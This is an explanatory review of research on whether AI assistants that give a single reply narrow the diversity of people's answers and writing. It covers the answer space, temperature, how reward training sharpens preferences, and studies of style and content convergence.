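# One Answer or Several: How AI Assistants Reply and What It Does to the Diversity of Human Thought

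## Questions that have more than one valid answer

An AI assistant is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that replies in ordinary language to whatever a person types. It usually gives one reply, and a great many people use the same few assistants. When a question has a single right answer, such as the capital of a country, the reply only needs to be accurate. But many questions have more than one valid answer. Researchers in computer science, psychology and philosophy have begun to ask whether giving only one reply makes people's writing, opinions and choices more alike, whether that does any harm, and whether assistants should show alternatives.

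A request to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers has several valid answers. Euclid's proof, from about 300 BC, multiplies together the primes in any finite list and adds 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the result's prime factors are missing from the list, and no finite list is complete. *A Few Proofs of the Infinitude of Primes*, a set of lecture notes by Dotsenko, gives a quite different proof alongside Euclid's. It uses the Fermat numbers (3, 5, 17, 257 and so on), which have the form 2^(2^n) + 1. No two of them share a prime factor, so each has at least one that the others lack. Since there are infinitely many Fermat numbers, there are infinitely many primes. Leonhard Euler's proof of 1737, which Quanta Magazine (2023) credits with arguably founding a whole branch of number theory, uses the fact that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4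 + … grows without limit, which it could not do if there were finitely many primes.

*Euclid's theorem on the infinitude of primes* (Meštrović, 2012), a survey that has been revised several times, lists 183 proofs in one edition, 44 of which concern primes in special sequences. It quotes the mathematician Michael Atiyah, who explains that having more than one proof is useful because different proofs have different strengths and generalize in different directions. Euclid's argument, for instance, carries over to polynomials. For *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked models released up to the end of 2025 ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, and the models produced only Euclid's proof. That proof is enough for someone who only wants to be convinced, but a student learning how to prove things might need others.

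### How a model arrives at one reply

An AI assistant writes its replies using a language model. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that a language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In the textbook's simplified example, the words "So long and thanks for" give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that ends the reply. Each reply is therefore one of many that the same question could have produced.

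Training determines how likely a model is to give each possible answer. The model first learns to predict text, mostly from the web. Post-training then changes how it replies. Developers train it on instructions paired with suitable responses. People or other models also compare pairs of candidate replies, and training makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. A further stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. So a model may have been trained on dozens of proofs about primes and still be very likely to give one particular proof.

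Temperature is a setting that makes the draw more or less predictable. The model computes a raw score *u* for each candidate token, and the program divides the scores by the temperature *τ* before it turns them into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/*τ*)

*Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the same textbook, calculates how temperature changes the probabilities of the four words above. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 the probability of the most likely word rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, so the model picks that word almost every time. At 10 the four words are almost equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27.

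Temperature mostly varies the wording of a reply rather than its ideas, because it acts on each token, and most tokens determine wording. When Kirsten and colleagues asked Gemini 3 for a story about a well-known chemist, it wrote about "The Father of Modern Chemistry" at a temperature of 1.0 and "The Man Who Relabeled the World" at 1.5, but both phrases referred to Antoine Lavoisier. Developers cannot change the temperature on some newer models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports the same for Claude Sonnet 5.

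### The answer space

The answer space of a question is the set of all its valid answers. The standard for validity is correctness for a factual question and logical soundness for a proof, and it may depend on values or social norms for a question about how to act. Kirsten and colleagues compare the answer space with the answers a model gives. A model's coverage is the set of valid answers it gives, and they call coverage narrow when the number of these answers is below some threshold. They don't set a specific threshold because a sensible one depends on how large the answer space is and what the person wants.

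Researchers can rarely list every valid answer to a question, so they use approximations. For questions about physicists, Kirsten and colleagues used a Wikipedia list of 1,077 names. For proofs, which can be worded in endless ways, they grouped replies by strategy. The choice of approximation can affect the result considerably. Wikipedia listed 12 proofs of Euclid's theorem in January 2026, while the literature contains at least 200, so a model that gave six proofs would cover half of Wikipedia's list but at most 3% of the proofs in the literature.

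A question can have several valid answers for either of two reasons. It may be underspecified, meaning that it leaves out a condition on which the answer depends: "Recommend me a good book" mentions neither the reader's age nor their language nor their taste. Or the question may be clear and the answer space simply large. Kirsten and colleagues combine the two considerations into four types of question, with these examples:

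| | Finite answer space | Infinite answer space |
|---|---|---|
| **Underspecified** | "Which continent is the most diverse?" | "Why do people lie?" |
| **Well specified** | "List the Nobel Prize winners from 2025." | "Write a poem about AI." |

The request for a proof about primes belongs in the same category as the poem. The reason a question has several valid answers matters because a person can supply a missing condition if the assistant asks for it, but someone who wants a proof has nothing to add and may not know that there is a choice. The categories overlap, though. The scheme treats "Name a well-known physicist" as underspecified, but one could just as well call it a clear request that many names would satisfy. The answer to the Nobel question contains several names, but there is only one complete list, so an assistant that gives that list leaves nothing out.

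To find out how common such questions are, Kirsten and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 500 queries from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. The model labeled 75% as having more than one valid answer and slightly more than 75% as underspecified. These figures are rough. They may be too high for two reasons. The sample contained only questions of 15 to 100 characters, and short questions give less detail. The instructions also counted a question as having several valid answers if different people could answer it differently, which can happen when some of them are simply wrong. But the figures may be too low because the sample excluded anything that did not end in a question mark, including most requests to write something, which have many valid answers almost by definition.

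### What counts as a different answer

Epistemic diversity is the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model offers or that a population holds. The idea comes from the philosophy of science, where writers such as Helen Longino have argued that a community with varied viewpoints can correct distortions that no single person would notice.

Automatic measures of diversity often mistake differences in wording for differences in substance. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, gave annotators 80 pairs of correct solutions to mathematics problems and asked whether both solutions in a pair took the same approach. Approaches differed if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates in place of pure geometry. The two annotators for each pair agreed 80% of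 the time, so even people sometimes disagree about what counts as a different approach. Two standard measures, one based on shared word pairs and the other on numerical representations of meaning, sometimes scored two versions of the same algebraic argument as further apart than two solutions that used different approaches but similar notation. Small rewrites, such as turning *y* = *mx* + *b* into *mx* − *y* + *b* = 0, were enough to cause the error. A report that a model gives diverse output is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted as diverse.

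Answers that are worded differently can be compared by what they rely on. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) used language models to write new proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* and recorded which earlier results each proof cited. By that measure, the AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as they were to the human proofs.

Random error also produces variety, but this variety isn't useful. When Kirsten and colleagues kept asking models for more names in various professions, 71% of the names from one small model, Qwen 2.5, were invalid for the profession. For example, it listed Aristotle as a well-known woman philosopher. The answer space contains only valid answers, so such errors don't add to a model's coverage.

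Epistemic diversity is easily confused with the representation of social groups, because much research on diversity in AI concerns whether systems treat demographic, cultural and political groups fairly. The two can overlap where groups know different things, but fair representation does not guarantee a wide range of answers. Suppose that farmers in three regions each have ten ways of keeping stored grain dry, all different. A reply that describes one method from each region represents the regions equally but omits 27 of the 30 methods. Kirsten and colleagues make the same point with an abstract diagram of three groups. A reply can also be epistemically diverse without representing any group, as when it gives five proofs about primes.

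### Four meanings of "several answers"

Proposals that assistants should give several answers can mean different things. One is to put the alternatives in a single reply, such as Euclid's proof followed by a sketch of Euler's. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) applies this to unclear questions by having a model list each interpretation with its answer. For "What other state ruled it?", one interpretation is that "other state" means the predecessor of Bohemia, and the answer listed with it is "Greater Moravia".

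An interface can also show complete candidate replies side by side and let the person choose, but the candidates may not differ in substance. If a model samples both replies from the same probability distribution, and Euclid has nearly all the probability, both will probably name Euclid.

People can also consult several models, and Kirsten and colleagues found some reason to expect that doing so adds new content. When asked to prove Fermat's little theorem, a basic result about primes and remainders, Gemini models consistently used induction, while GPT models tended to derive it from Euler's theorem. The *Elements* study is less encouraging, because it found that AI proofs resembled one another even across models.

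The remaining option is to give each user a single answer but vary it between users. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates research communities that use AI recommendations and tests two ways of doing this. Randomization picks one of several high-scoring options, whereas an ordinary system would always recommend the best one. Personalization fits the recommendation to each user's situation. With either method, users still see only one answer and may never learn that there were others.

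An assistant hedges when it gives one answer and expresses doubt about it, which lowers the reader's confidence without telling them what else might be true. An assistant that declines to answer gives none of the possible answers. When a question is underspecified, an assistant can list alternatives or ask for the missing condition, which narrows the possible answers, perhaps to one. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* allows up to five interpretations in a reply and suggests that a clarifying question may work better when there are more.

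Models seldom ask clarifying questions when a question is ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, sorted replies into direct answers, refusals and clarifying questions. Models often correctly labeled a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but when asked to answer such questions, they overwhelmingly did so directly. They asked even fewer clarifying questions when given retrieved documents. The study had no separate category for replies that set out two readings and answer both, so it doesn't show how often models do that.

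### One person and a whole population

Diversity in what one person sees is separate from diversity across a population, and a change that increases one may do little for the other. For example, thirty students might each ask an assistant to write about a famous physicist. If they all receive an essay on Einstein, there is no diversity of either kind. If each receives an essay on a different physicist, each student still sees only one name, but the class as a whole sees thirty. If they all receive the same list of five physicists, each student sees five names, but so does the class as a whole.

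Personalizing an AI model's choices can help keep people different from one another while making each person's own choices less varied. *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o choose repeatedly between pairs of Facebook pages that each of 1,000 users already followed, and compared its picks with random picks from the same pairs. With no information about the user, the model favoured popular pages and so made people's choices less distinctive (a standardized effect of 0.21). With a profile of the user, that loss shrank to 0.08, but the range of topics within each person's choices narrowed by 0.31, compared with 0.21 without the profile. The effects are small, and choosing between two pages that someone already likes is an artificial task.

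Homogenization is a fall in the differences between people's texts, ideas, opinions or choices. It can happen even when every user benefits. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) starts from this situation, in which an AI agent improves each person's work and saves effort while the works people produce independently grow more alike.

### The argument for showing alternatives

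The case for having assistants show alternatives has five premises:

1. Models ordinarily give few of the valid answers to a question.
2. People take those answers over into what they write, believe and choose.
3. The convergence that results has a cost, above all for what people come to know together.
4. Showing several answers reduces the convergence or its cost.
5. Assistants can learn when to show several answers and when to give one.

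A model's narrow range of replies would have little effect on human thought if people used them as a starting point and then developed their own ideas. If people's ideas do converge, that may be harmless or beneficial, as when everyone learns the correct dose of a medicine. Even if convergence does harm, that alone would not justify showing alternatives, because a million people who read the same five suggestions might converge on the first one.

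Kirsten and colleagues accept that a canonical or concise answer is often the right one. But they are concerned about cases where people want to explore, learn or compare, where valid knowledge is hard to reach by other means, and where repeated exposure draws a whole population to the same few examples. An assistant would have to recognize these cases from the question, often without knowing who is asking or what the answer is for.

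## Why language models keep giving the same few answers

The argument for showing alternatives assumes that models usually give only a few of the valid answers. Kirsten and colleagues tested this by giving ten models 36 requests about well-known people. The requests combined six professions (chemist, composer, computer scientist, physicist, poet and woman philosopher) with six formats, such as a bare name, a quotation or a short story. Four of the models were commercial models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the other six were mostly small models that anyone can download. Each model answered each request 100 times in separate conversations, and GPT-4o identified the person each reply was mainly about.

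Accessible diversity is the range of valid answers a model gives under ordinary prompting, including when many users ask the same thing. It was low for every model. In ten replies to the same request, the average number of different valid names ranged from 1.9 (Gemini 3) to 4 (Qwen 2.5). When the researchers asked Llama 4 100 times for a short article about a well-known physicist, it wrote about Stephen Hawking every time.

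Together, the ten models named between 2% and 24% of the people on Wikipedia's list for each profession. The share was highest for women philosophers (77 of 316) and lowest for composers (121 of 4,983). These percentages exaggerate how narrow the models' answers are, because a list of almost 5,000 composers includes many who are not well known. Stronger evidence of narrowness is that none of the models' 6,000 replies about composers was about John Williams or Hans Zimmer.

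The researchers also gave each model nine mathematical problems with several known proofs, ten times each. Most models used only a few strategies, as they did with Euclid's proof about primes.

### Asking for more answers

A model that gives only two different names in ten replies may still be able to give many more. Latent diversity is the range of valid answers a model gives when repeatedly asked for new ones, with earlier answers excluded. To measure it, Kirsten and colleagues started a new conversation for each request, listed everyone the model had already named, and told it to write about someone else. Few people would do this, so the researchers also tried two more natural approaches. In one, they stayed in the same conversation and asked nine times, "Can you suggest a different person?" In the other, they asked for ten different responses at once. They used these three approaches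 only for the professions, not for the proofs.

With ten responses per request, all three approaches produced more valid names than ordinary sampling did, for every model:

| Way of asking | Median gain per model, in distinct valid names across all 36 requests | Distinct valid names from all ten models together |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | – | 227 |
| Excluding earlier answers | +85 | 275 |
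| Follow-up requests | +83 | 511 |
| Ten answers at once | +51 | 345 |

For a single request, the average rose from 2.9 names under ordinary sampling to 7.8 with exclusions and 8.2 with follow-up requests. So a person who keeps asking for someone else gets about as much variety as one who lists every earlier answer. Across models, follow-up requests produced far more variety than exclusions. They led each model to names that the others didn't give, while exclusions pushed different models toward the same next-most-famous people.

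Over 100 rounds in all, the exclusion method produced an average of 88 valid names per request from Gemini 3, 69 from Llama 3.1, 31 from Qwen 3 and only 26 from Qwen 2.5. The list did not grow in 22% of rounds, mostly because the model repeated a name already on it. The share was lowest for Gemini 3 (5%) and highest for Qwen 3 (42%). Harder probing also produced many invalid names from Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Mistral. The extra variety is therefore real for the stronger models, but a user of a weak one would have to check each new name.

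### Repetition within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) went beyond famous people to test the kinds of requests people actually make. They built Infinity-Chat, a dataset of 26,070 open-ended queries from the WildChat conversations. Of these, 58% ask for creative content and 15% ask for ideas. They put 100 of the queries to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25, with 50 replies per model to each query.

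The study measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A score of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8, while randomly paired replies to different queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Replies from different models were almost as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two versions of Qwen returned an identical motto for a page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map of 1,250 replies, most gathered around "time is a river" and a smaller group around "time is a weaver".

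Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed part of the same data and showed that the similarity scores exaggerate the problem. The random pairs used for comparison were replies to different queries, which share no topic, so almost any two sensible replies to one query look alike beside them. A better baseline is pairs of replies to the same query that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs have median similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as only a guide to the scale.

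The reanalysis also found one dominant metaphor instead of two groups. A language model labeled what each reply compared time to. Of the replies from 43 of the original models, 90% compared time to a river and only 3% to weaving. Of 750 replies from 15 more recent models, 80.5% used a river, and there were many rarer comparisons, such as a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Many of these rarer comparisons came from five models that offered several metaphors to choose from instead of picking one. Replies about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so they are a poor guide to the other topics.

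Neither study compares models with people. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and human writers might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies but suspected that language models had written most of what they received, and left those replies out.

One-word answers can be counted directly, which avoids the difficulties with similarity scores. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 44 models from more than a dozen developers to pick a word, four times each. "Serendipity" made up 41% of all answers, and 27 models gave it at least once. When the models were asked for a tree, 94% of answers were "oak"; for a tool, 94% were "hammer"; and for a flower, 91% were "rose". People might well say "hammer" too, but it seems very unlikely that two in five would pick "serendipity". In other languages the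 models settled on other words, such as "sun" in Russian and "cat" in Japanese. Within the Claude, GPT, Qwen and Grok families, later releases gave more conventional answers than earlier ones, though the latest flagship models partly reversed the trend. The models answered with reasoning switched off, and each question had only one wording, so the exact percentages could change under other conditions.

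### How reward training sharpens a model's preferences

A model that has only learned to predict text already gives some answers more often than others, because those answers are more common in its training data. Post-training can turn a mild preference into a near-certainty. The mathematics of this effect is clearest for the stage in which developers reward replies that people like.

In the standard version of this stage, developers first train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a reply *y* and gives it a score *r*(*y*). They then adjust the language model so that its replies earn high scores. Without some restraint it could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the original model gives reply *y*, and π(*y*) the probability after training. Training tries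 to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of *r*(*y*) under π − *β* · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The term KL(π ‖ π₀), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under π of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)). It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they move apart. The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π is

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

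where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can rearrange the quantity above into *β* log *Z* − *β* · KL(π ‖ π\*). Training can't change *Z*, and a divergence is never negative, so the total is largest when π equals π\*.

Suppose a question has two equally good answers, and the original model gives one 60% of the time and the other 40%. If both earn the same reward, the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so they stay at 60% and 40%. Reward training therefore doesn't have to narrow a model's answers. It does so when equally good answers earn different rewards, and a small difference is enough if the penalty is weak. With *β* = 0.1, if the more common answer earns 0.2 more reward, the formula multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, which turns 60% and 40% into 92% and 8%.

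Jiang and colleagues found signs that reward models give different scores to equally good answers. They collected 31,250 human judgments of replies to Infinity-Chat queries, 25 for each item. Scores from six leading reward models followed the average human rating less closely among replies that people rated about equally than among replies in general. Some of this drop is inevitable because small differences are harder to predict, but training uses the scores whether or not they reflect real differences in quality.

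Errors that favored each answer equally often would not push a model consistently toward its most common ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the errors have a direction, because people prefer familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things more after seeing them often, and that they judge text that is easy to read to be more truthful. The paper treats the original model's own probability as a measure of how typical a reply is, and writes the reward as

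*r*(*y*) = *r*ₜᵣᵤₑ(*y*) + *α* log π₀(*y*)

Here *r*ₜᵣᵤₑ is how good the reply really is, and *α* is the weight that raters give to familiarity. Putting this into the formula for π\* produces an extra factor of exp(*α* log π₀(*y*)/*β*), which is the same as π₀(*y*) raised to the power *α*/*β*. The result is

π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)^*γ* · exp(*r*ₜᵣᵤₑ(*y*)/*β*), with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

Whenever raters give any weight to familiarity, *γ* is above 1. In the example, a power of 3 turns 0.6 into 0.216 and 0.4 into 0.064. Dividing each by their sum gives 77% and 23%. At a power of 10, the more common answer has a probability of about 98% and the other about 2%, although the two are equally good.

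The effective number of answers is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, so two equally common answers count as 2 and a single answer counts as 1. The original shares of 60% and 40% give 1.9. A power of 3 lowers this to 1.5, and a power of 10 lowers it to 1.03. A user who asks once wouldn't notice the change, since either answer is good. But among a thousand users, a power of 10 reduces the number who see the less common answer from about 400 to about 17.

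To test whether raters favor familiar text, *Verbalized Sampling* used HelpSteer, a collection of replies that people had rated for correctness and helpfulness. It compared 6,874 pairs of replies, where both replies in a pair answered the same request and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful. The estimate of *α* was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5. Each additional standard deviation of typicality raised the odds of a higher helpfulness rating by more than 40%.

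This is good evidence that raters favor typical text, but it doesn't establish how much sharpening follows. Equally correct replies can still differ in clarity or completeness, and conventional wording may be clearer. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply, so dividing 0.57 by a developer's *β* doesn't give the power. The powers of 3 and 10 are illustrations, and no one has measured the power for a commercial assistant.

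### Other stages of training

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that models lose variety even without training on human preferences, so raters' taste isn't the whole explanation. The researchers asked models to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and repeated each request 200 times. They scored the results by total variation distance, which is 0 when the observed shares match the stated ones and 1 when they have no overlap. Mistral 7B had been trained on example replies but, according to its public description, had no reward stage based on human preferences. Its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.20 for the version without post-training.

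OLMo 2's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, so the effect of each stage can be measured. Before post-training, its distance was 0.24. Training on example replies raised it to 0.32, training on preferred and rejected replies to 0.41, and rewards for checkable answers to 0.44. More training does not by itself increase the distance. A version of Qwen 2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, but not on following instructions, did slightly better than the original (0.17 against 0.20), while the version with post-training scored 0.54. The models without post-training weren't reliable either, so post-training worsened an existing weakness.

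Training a model on example replies can narrow its answers simply because the examples are alike. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The same paper cites work by Liu, who found that training on example replies preserved variety and that the later stage of training on preferences reduced it. After that stage, between 40% and 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test produced replies with only one meaning. However, TruthfulQA checks whether models repeat common misconceptions, so for many of its questions users should want replies with only one meaning.

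These findings conflict less than they seem to, because developers train their models differently. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research by Karouzos and colleagues in which some model families lost most of their variety during training on examples and others during training on preferences. In some of the paper's own experiments, a model's output was more varied than the human text it was supposed to match. Narrow output is common in language models but not inevitable.

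### Why a higher temperature does not cure it

Raising the temperature would exactly reverse sharpening if it applied to whole answers. Dividing the raw scores by *τ* raises each probability to the power 1/*τ*, so a temperature of 3 would turn 77% and 23% back into 60% and 40%. But temperature acts on one token at a time, and it evens out the probabilities at every step, including steps where only a few tokens make sense.

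Suppose that at some point in a reply, the most likely token has a probability of 95%, ten good alternatives have 0.1% each, and 4,000 nonsensical tokens have 0.001% each. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The most likely token falls to 7%, but the ten good alternatives together rise only from 1% to 2%, while the nonsensical tokens rise from 4% to 91%.

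The numbers are invented, but Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in real models in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They forced a model to continue with each possible next token in turn, let it finish the text and had another model judge whether the result made sense. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed among those ranked below the few favorites, so raising the temperature moved much of the probability to invalid tokens instead of rare valid ones. They also mention that GPT-5.5, a newer model, kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when they asked for a random city in the world.

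Developers can instead cut off the less likely tokens before drawing one. But models rank some invalid tokens above valid ones, so a strict cutoff removes many valid tokens and a loose one keeps invalid ones. Larger models were only slightly better at this ranking. The loss of valid tokens also compounds over a reply. If a cutoff removes a tenth of the valid continuations at each of 20 points, only 12% of the valid replies remain possible.

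The gap between a model's top option and the rest can also be too wide for a user to even out by raising the temperature. Jang and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o's raw score for its top option was 14 points above the next, which makes the top option about 1.2 million times as likely. A 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17, and the interface allows at most 2.

Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with a cutoff method called min-p, which keeps only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one. Still, 61% of pairs of replies scored above 0.8 for similarity, which they took as a reason to look for solutions in training as well. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p has never been shown to increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence against other methods that leave the model unchanged. Schaeffer's group got more variety just by changing the request.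 When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would produce, the most common idea's share of classifiable replies fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not check whether the new metaphors were any good.

### Answers a model lacks and answers it does not volunteer

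An answer may be missing because the model never learned it, or because the model learned it but rarely gives it. If the model never learned it, no way of asking will bring it out, and someone who needs it would have to use another model or look it up.

Stronger models can produce much of the missing variety when asked for it. Gemini 3 gave the fewest names under ordinary sampling, 1.9 in ten replies, and the most when told to exclude earlier names, 88 in 100 rounds. Similarly, when Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, it chose A in all 200 calls, but when they asked it to describe the split in a single reply, it gave the correct percentages. On 100 questions from US opinion surveys, asking GPT-4o once for the spread of answers came about twice as close to the real results as having it play different respondents in 100 replies (a distance of 0.22 against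 0.46). *Verbalized Sampling* uses this ability to increase variety by asking for several answers along with their probabilities.

Low latent diversity is harder to interpret, because a model may have run out of valid names or may have lost track of a long list of exclusions. The invalid names from Qwen 2.5, a model with only 3 billion parameters, suggest that it had run out. Over the first ten rounds, Qwen 3 gave 102 valid names across all requests when it had to avoid a list, and 159 when the researchers just asked for a different person each time. It could evidently produce more valid names than the exclusion method brought out.

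The format of the request also matters. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4o produced 85 different valid poets when asked to name one, but only one when asked for a short story about a poet. Lack of knowledge can't explain the drop. The stories may have been about invented poets, which is reasonable in fiction but counts as a failure when the test looks for real people.

Nobody yet knows which explanation applies to proofs. Kirsten and colleagues used only ordinary sampling to collect proofs, so their results don't show how many others a model could write if a student asked for a different one.

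## What assistants do to the variety of people's writing

People who write with an assistant may adopt some parts of its replies and not others, so their texts can become more alike in wording and style, in ideas and content, or in cultural reference. Cultural reference includes the foods, festivals and public figures that writers mention and the viewpoint from which they describe them. Two people writing about their favorite festival might both choose Diwali but describe it in quite different sentences. They might choose Diwali and Christmas but use the same phrases about family and friends. Or a writer who celebrates Diwali might explain it as if to readers who have never heard of it. Cultural reference overlaps with wording and content, but convergence there is usually one-way, with writers from one culture moving toward the norms of another.

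### Style after a model has edited the text

The largest body of evidence concerns style. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analyzed more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. One experiment used 1,000 stories from a Reddit forum and 1,000 computer-science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release. Three older models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro) polished or rephrased them. The researchers scored every text for writing complexity, a measure that combines several linguistic features, and compared the variance of the scores before and after. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it is low when the texts are about equally complex.

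The main results cover twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text. Variance fell significantly in ten of them, by 21% to 50%, and showed no clear change in another. It rose by 23% in the last, where Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of abstracts. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical distance from the average shrank by less in those ten, about 11% to 29%.

The rewrites mostly preserved the content, with an embedding similarity to the original above 0.95 in 87% of cases. In one example, a captive strapped to a chair can still turn from side to side. When the researchers asked for an academic style, GPT-3.5 wrote that "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained". The fact is the same, but the captive no longer seems to be narrating. No writers took part in this experiment, so it measures what happens when a writer accepts every change, whereas one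 who reads the edited version might restore a favorite phrase.

Sourati and colleagues also tested whether editing by a model hides authors' traits. They trained programs to predict these traits from people's writing and scored the predictions from 0 to 1. After a model rewrote the texts, the score for political affiliation fell from 0.66 to 0.59, compared with 0.49 for guessing. The score for age group fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 for guessing. The programs also labeled authors as older, and as Democrats, too often. But the programs were trained on the original texts and tested on rewritten ones, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar style. A program trained on rewritten texts might recover part of it.

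A further analysis overstates the loss. It reports that many known links between word use and personality disappear after rewriting, such as the link between extraversion and pronouns. That correlation was already tiny and fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, which was enough to make it statistically insignificant. Other links did weaken considerably. For instance, the difference between men's and women's use of negative emotion words shrank by almost two thirds.

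### What trends over time can show about cause

Sourati and colleagues tested whether style has become less varied in everyday writing by tracking three collections of texts month by month from January 2018. The collections were 318,490 Reddit stories and 80,238 computer-science abstracts, both up to November 2024, and 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch, up to November 2023. For each month, they calculated the variance of writing complexity and the share of texts that the detection program Binoculars flagged as AI-written.

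They then fitted a trend line that could jump and change slope at ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A separate method, the Granger causality test, checks whether past variance and past AI use together predict a month's variance better than past variance alone.

| | Trend before the release | Jump at the release | Change in slope afterwards | Did AI use predict later variance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
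| **Computer-science abstracts** | Falling | None clear | Downward | Yes, using the previous 5 months |
| **Reddit stories** | None clear | None clear | Downward | Yes, using the previous 20 months |
| **Patch news** | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Downward, barely significant | No |

Variance declined relative to its earlier trend in all three collections, as one would expect if AI were making style more uniform. But the abstracts were already converging before ChatGPT existed, so something else also contributed there. The sharp drop at Patch is also hard to attribute to AI, because few reporters can have adopted ChatGPT in its first weeks and Patch is the only collection where AI use did not predict variance. A change in the site's contributors or editing would explain the drop at least as well.

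A Granger test can show that AI use predicts later drops in variance, but not that it causes them. A third factor, such as an influx of new authors, could produce the same result by raising AI use first and lowering variance later. The Reddit result is particularly fragile because the model used 20 months of past AI use to predict each month's variance, and the data include only 24 months after the release. Binoculars, the AI detector, flags text that a language model can easily predict, so it might flag more of people's writing if that writing became more uniform for some other reason.

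The study has no comparison with similar writers who had no access to AI, though one would be much stronger evidence. The rewriting experiment shows that models can make style more uniform, so they probably contributed to the trends, but how much is unknown.

### Ideas and content

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) reports an early experiment on how a model's ideas end up in people's essays. The researchers hired 38 experienced writers to answer questions such as what students most need to learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Writers working with a model could press a key to see five possible continuations. The experiment produced 300 essays, ten on each of ten topics under each condition.

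A language model reduced every essay to a list of about seven key points. For an essay *d* in the set *D* of essays on the same topic, Padmakumar and He defined homogenization as its average similarity to the others:

hom(*d*) = (1 / (|*D*| − 1)) · Σ sim(*d*, *d*′), where the sum runs over every other essay *d*′ in *D*

The average was 0.154 for essays that people wrote alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only InstructGPT made a significant difference. When the researchers grouped similar key points, the number of distinct points was 94% of the total for solo essays, 93% with GPT-3 and 88% with InstructGPT. Stricter and looser groupings changed the percentages but not the order.

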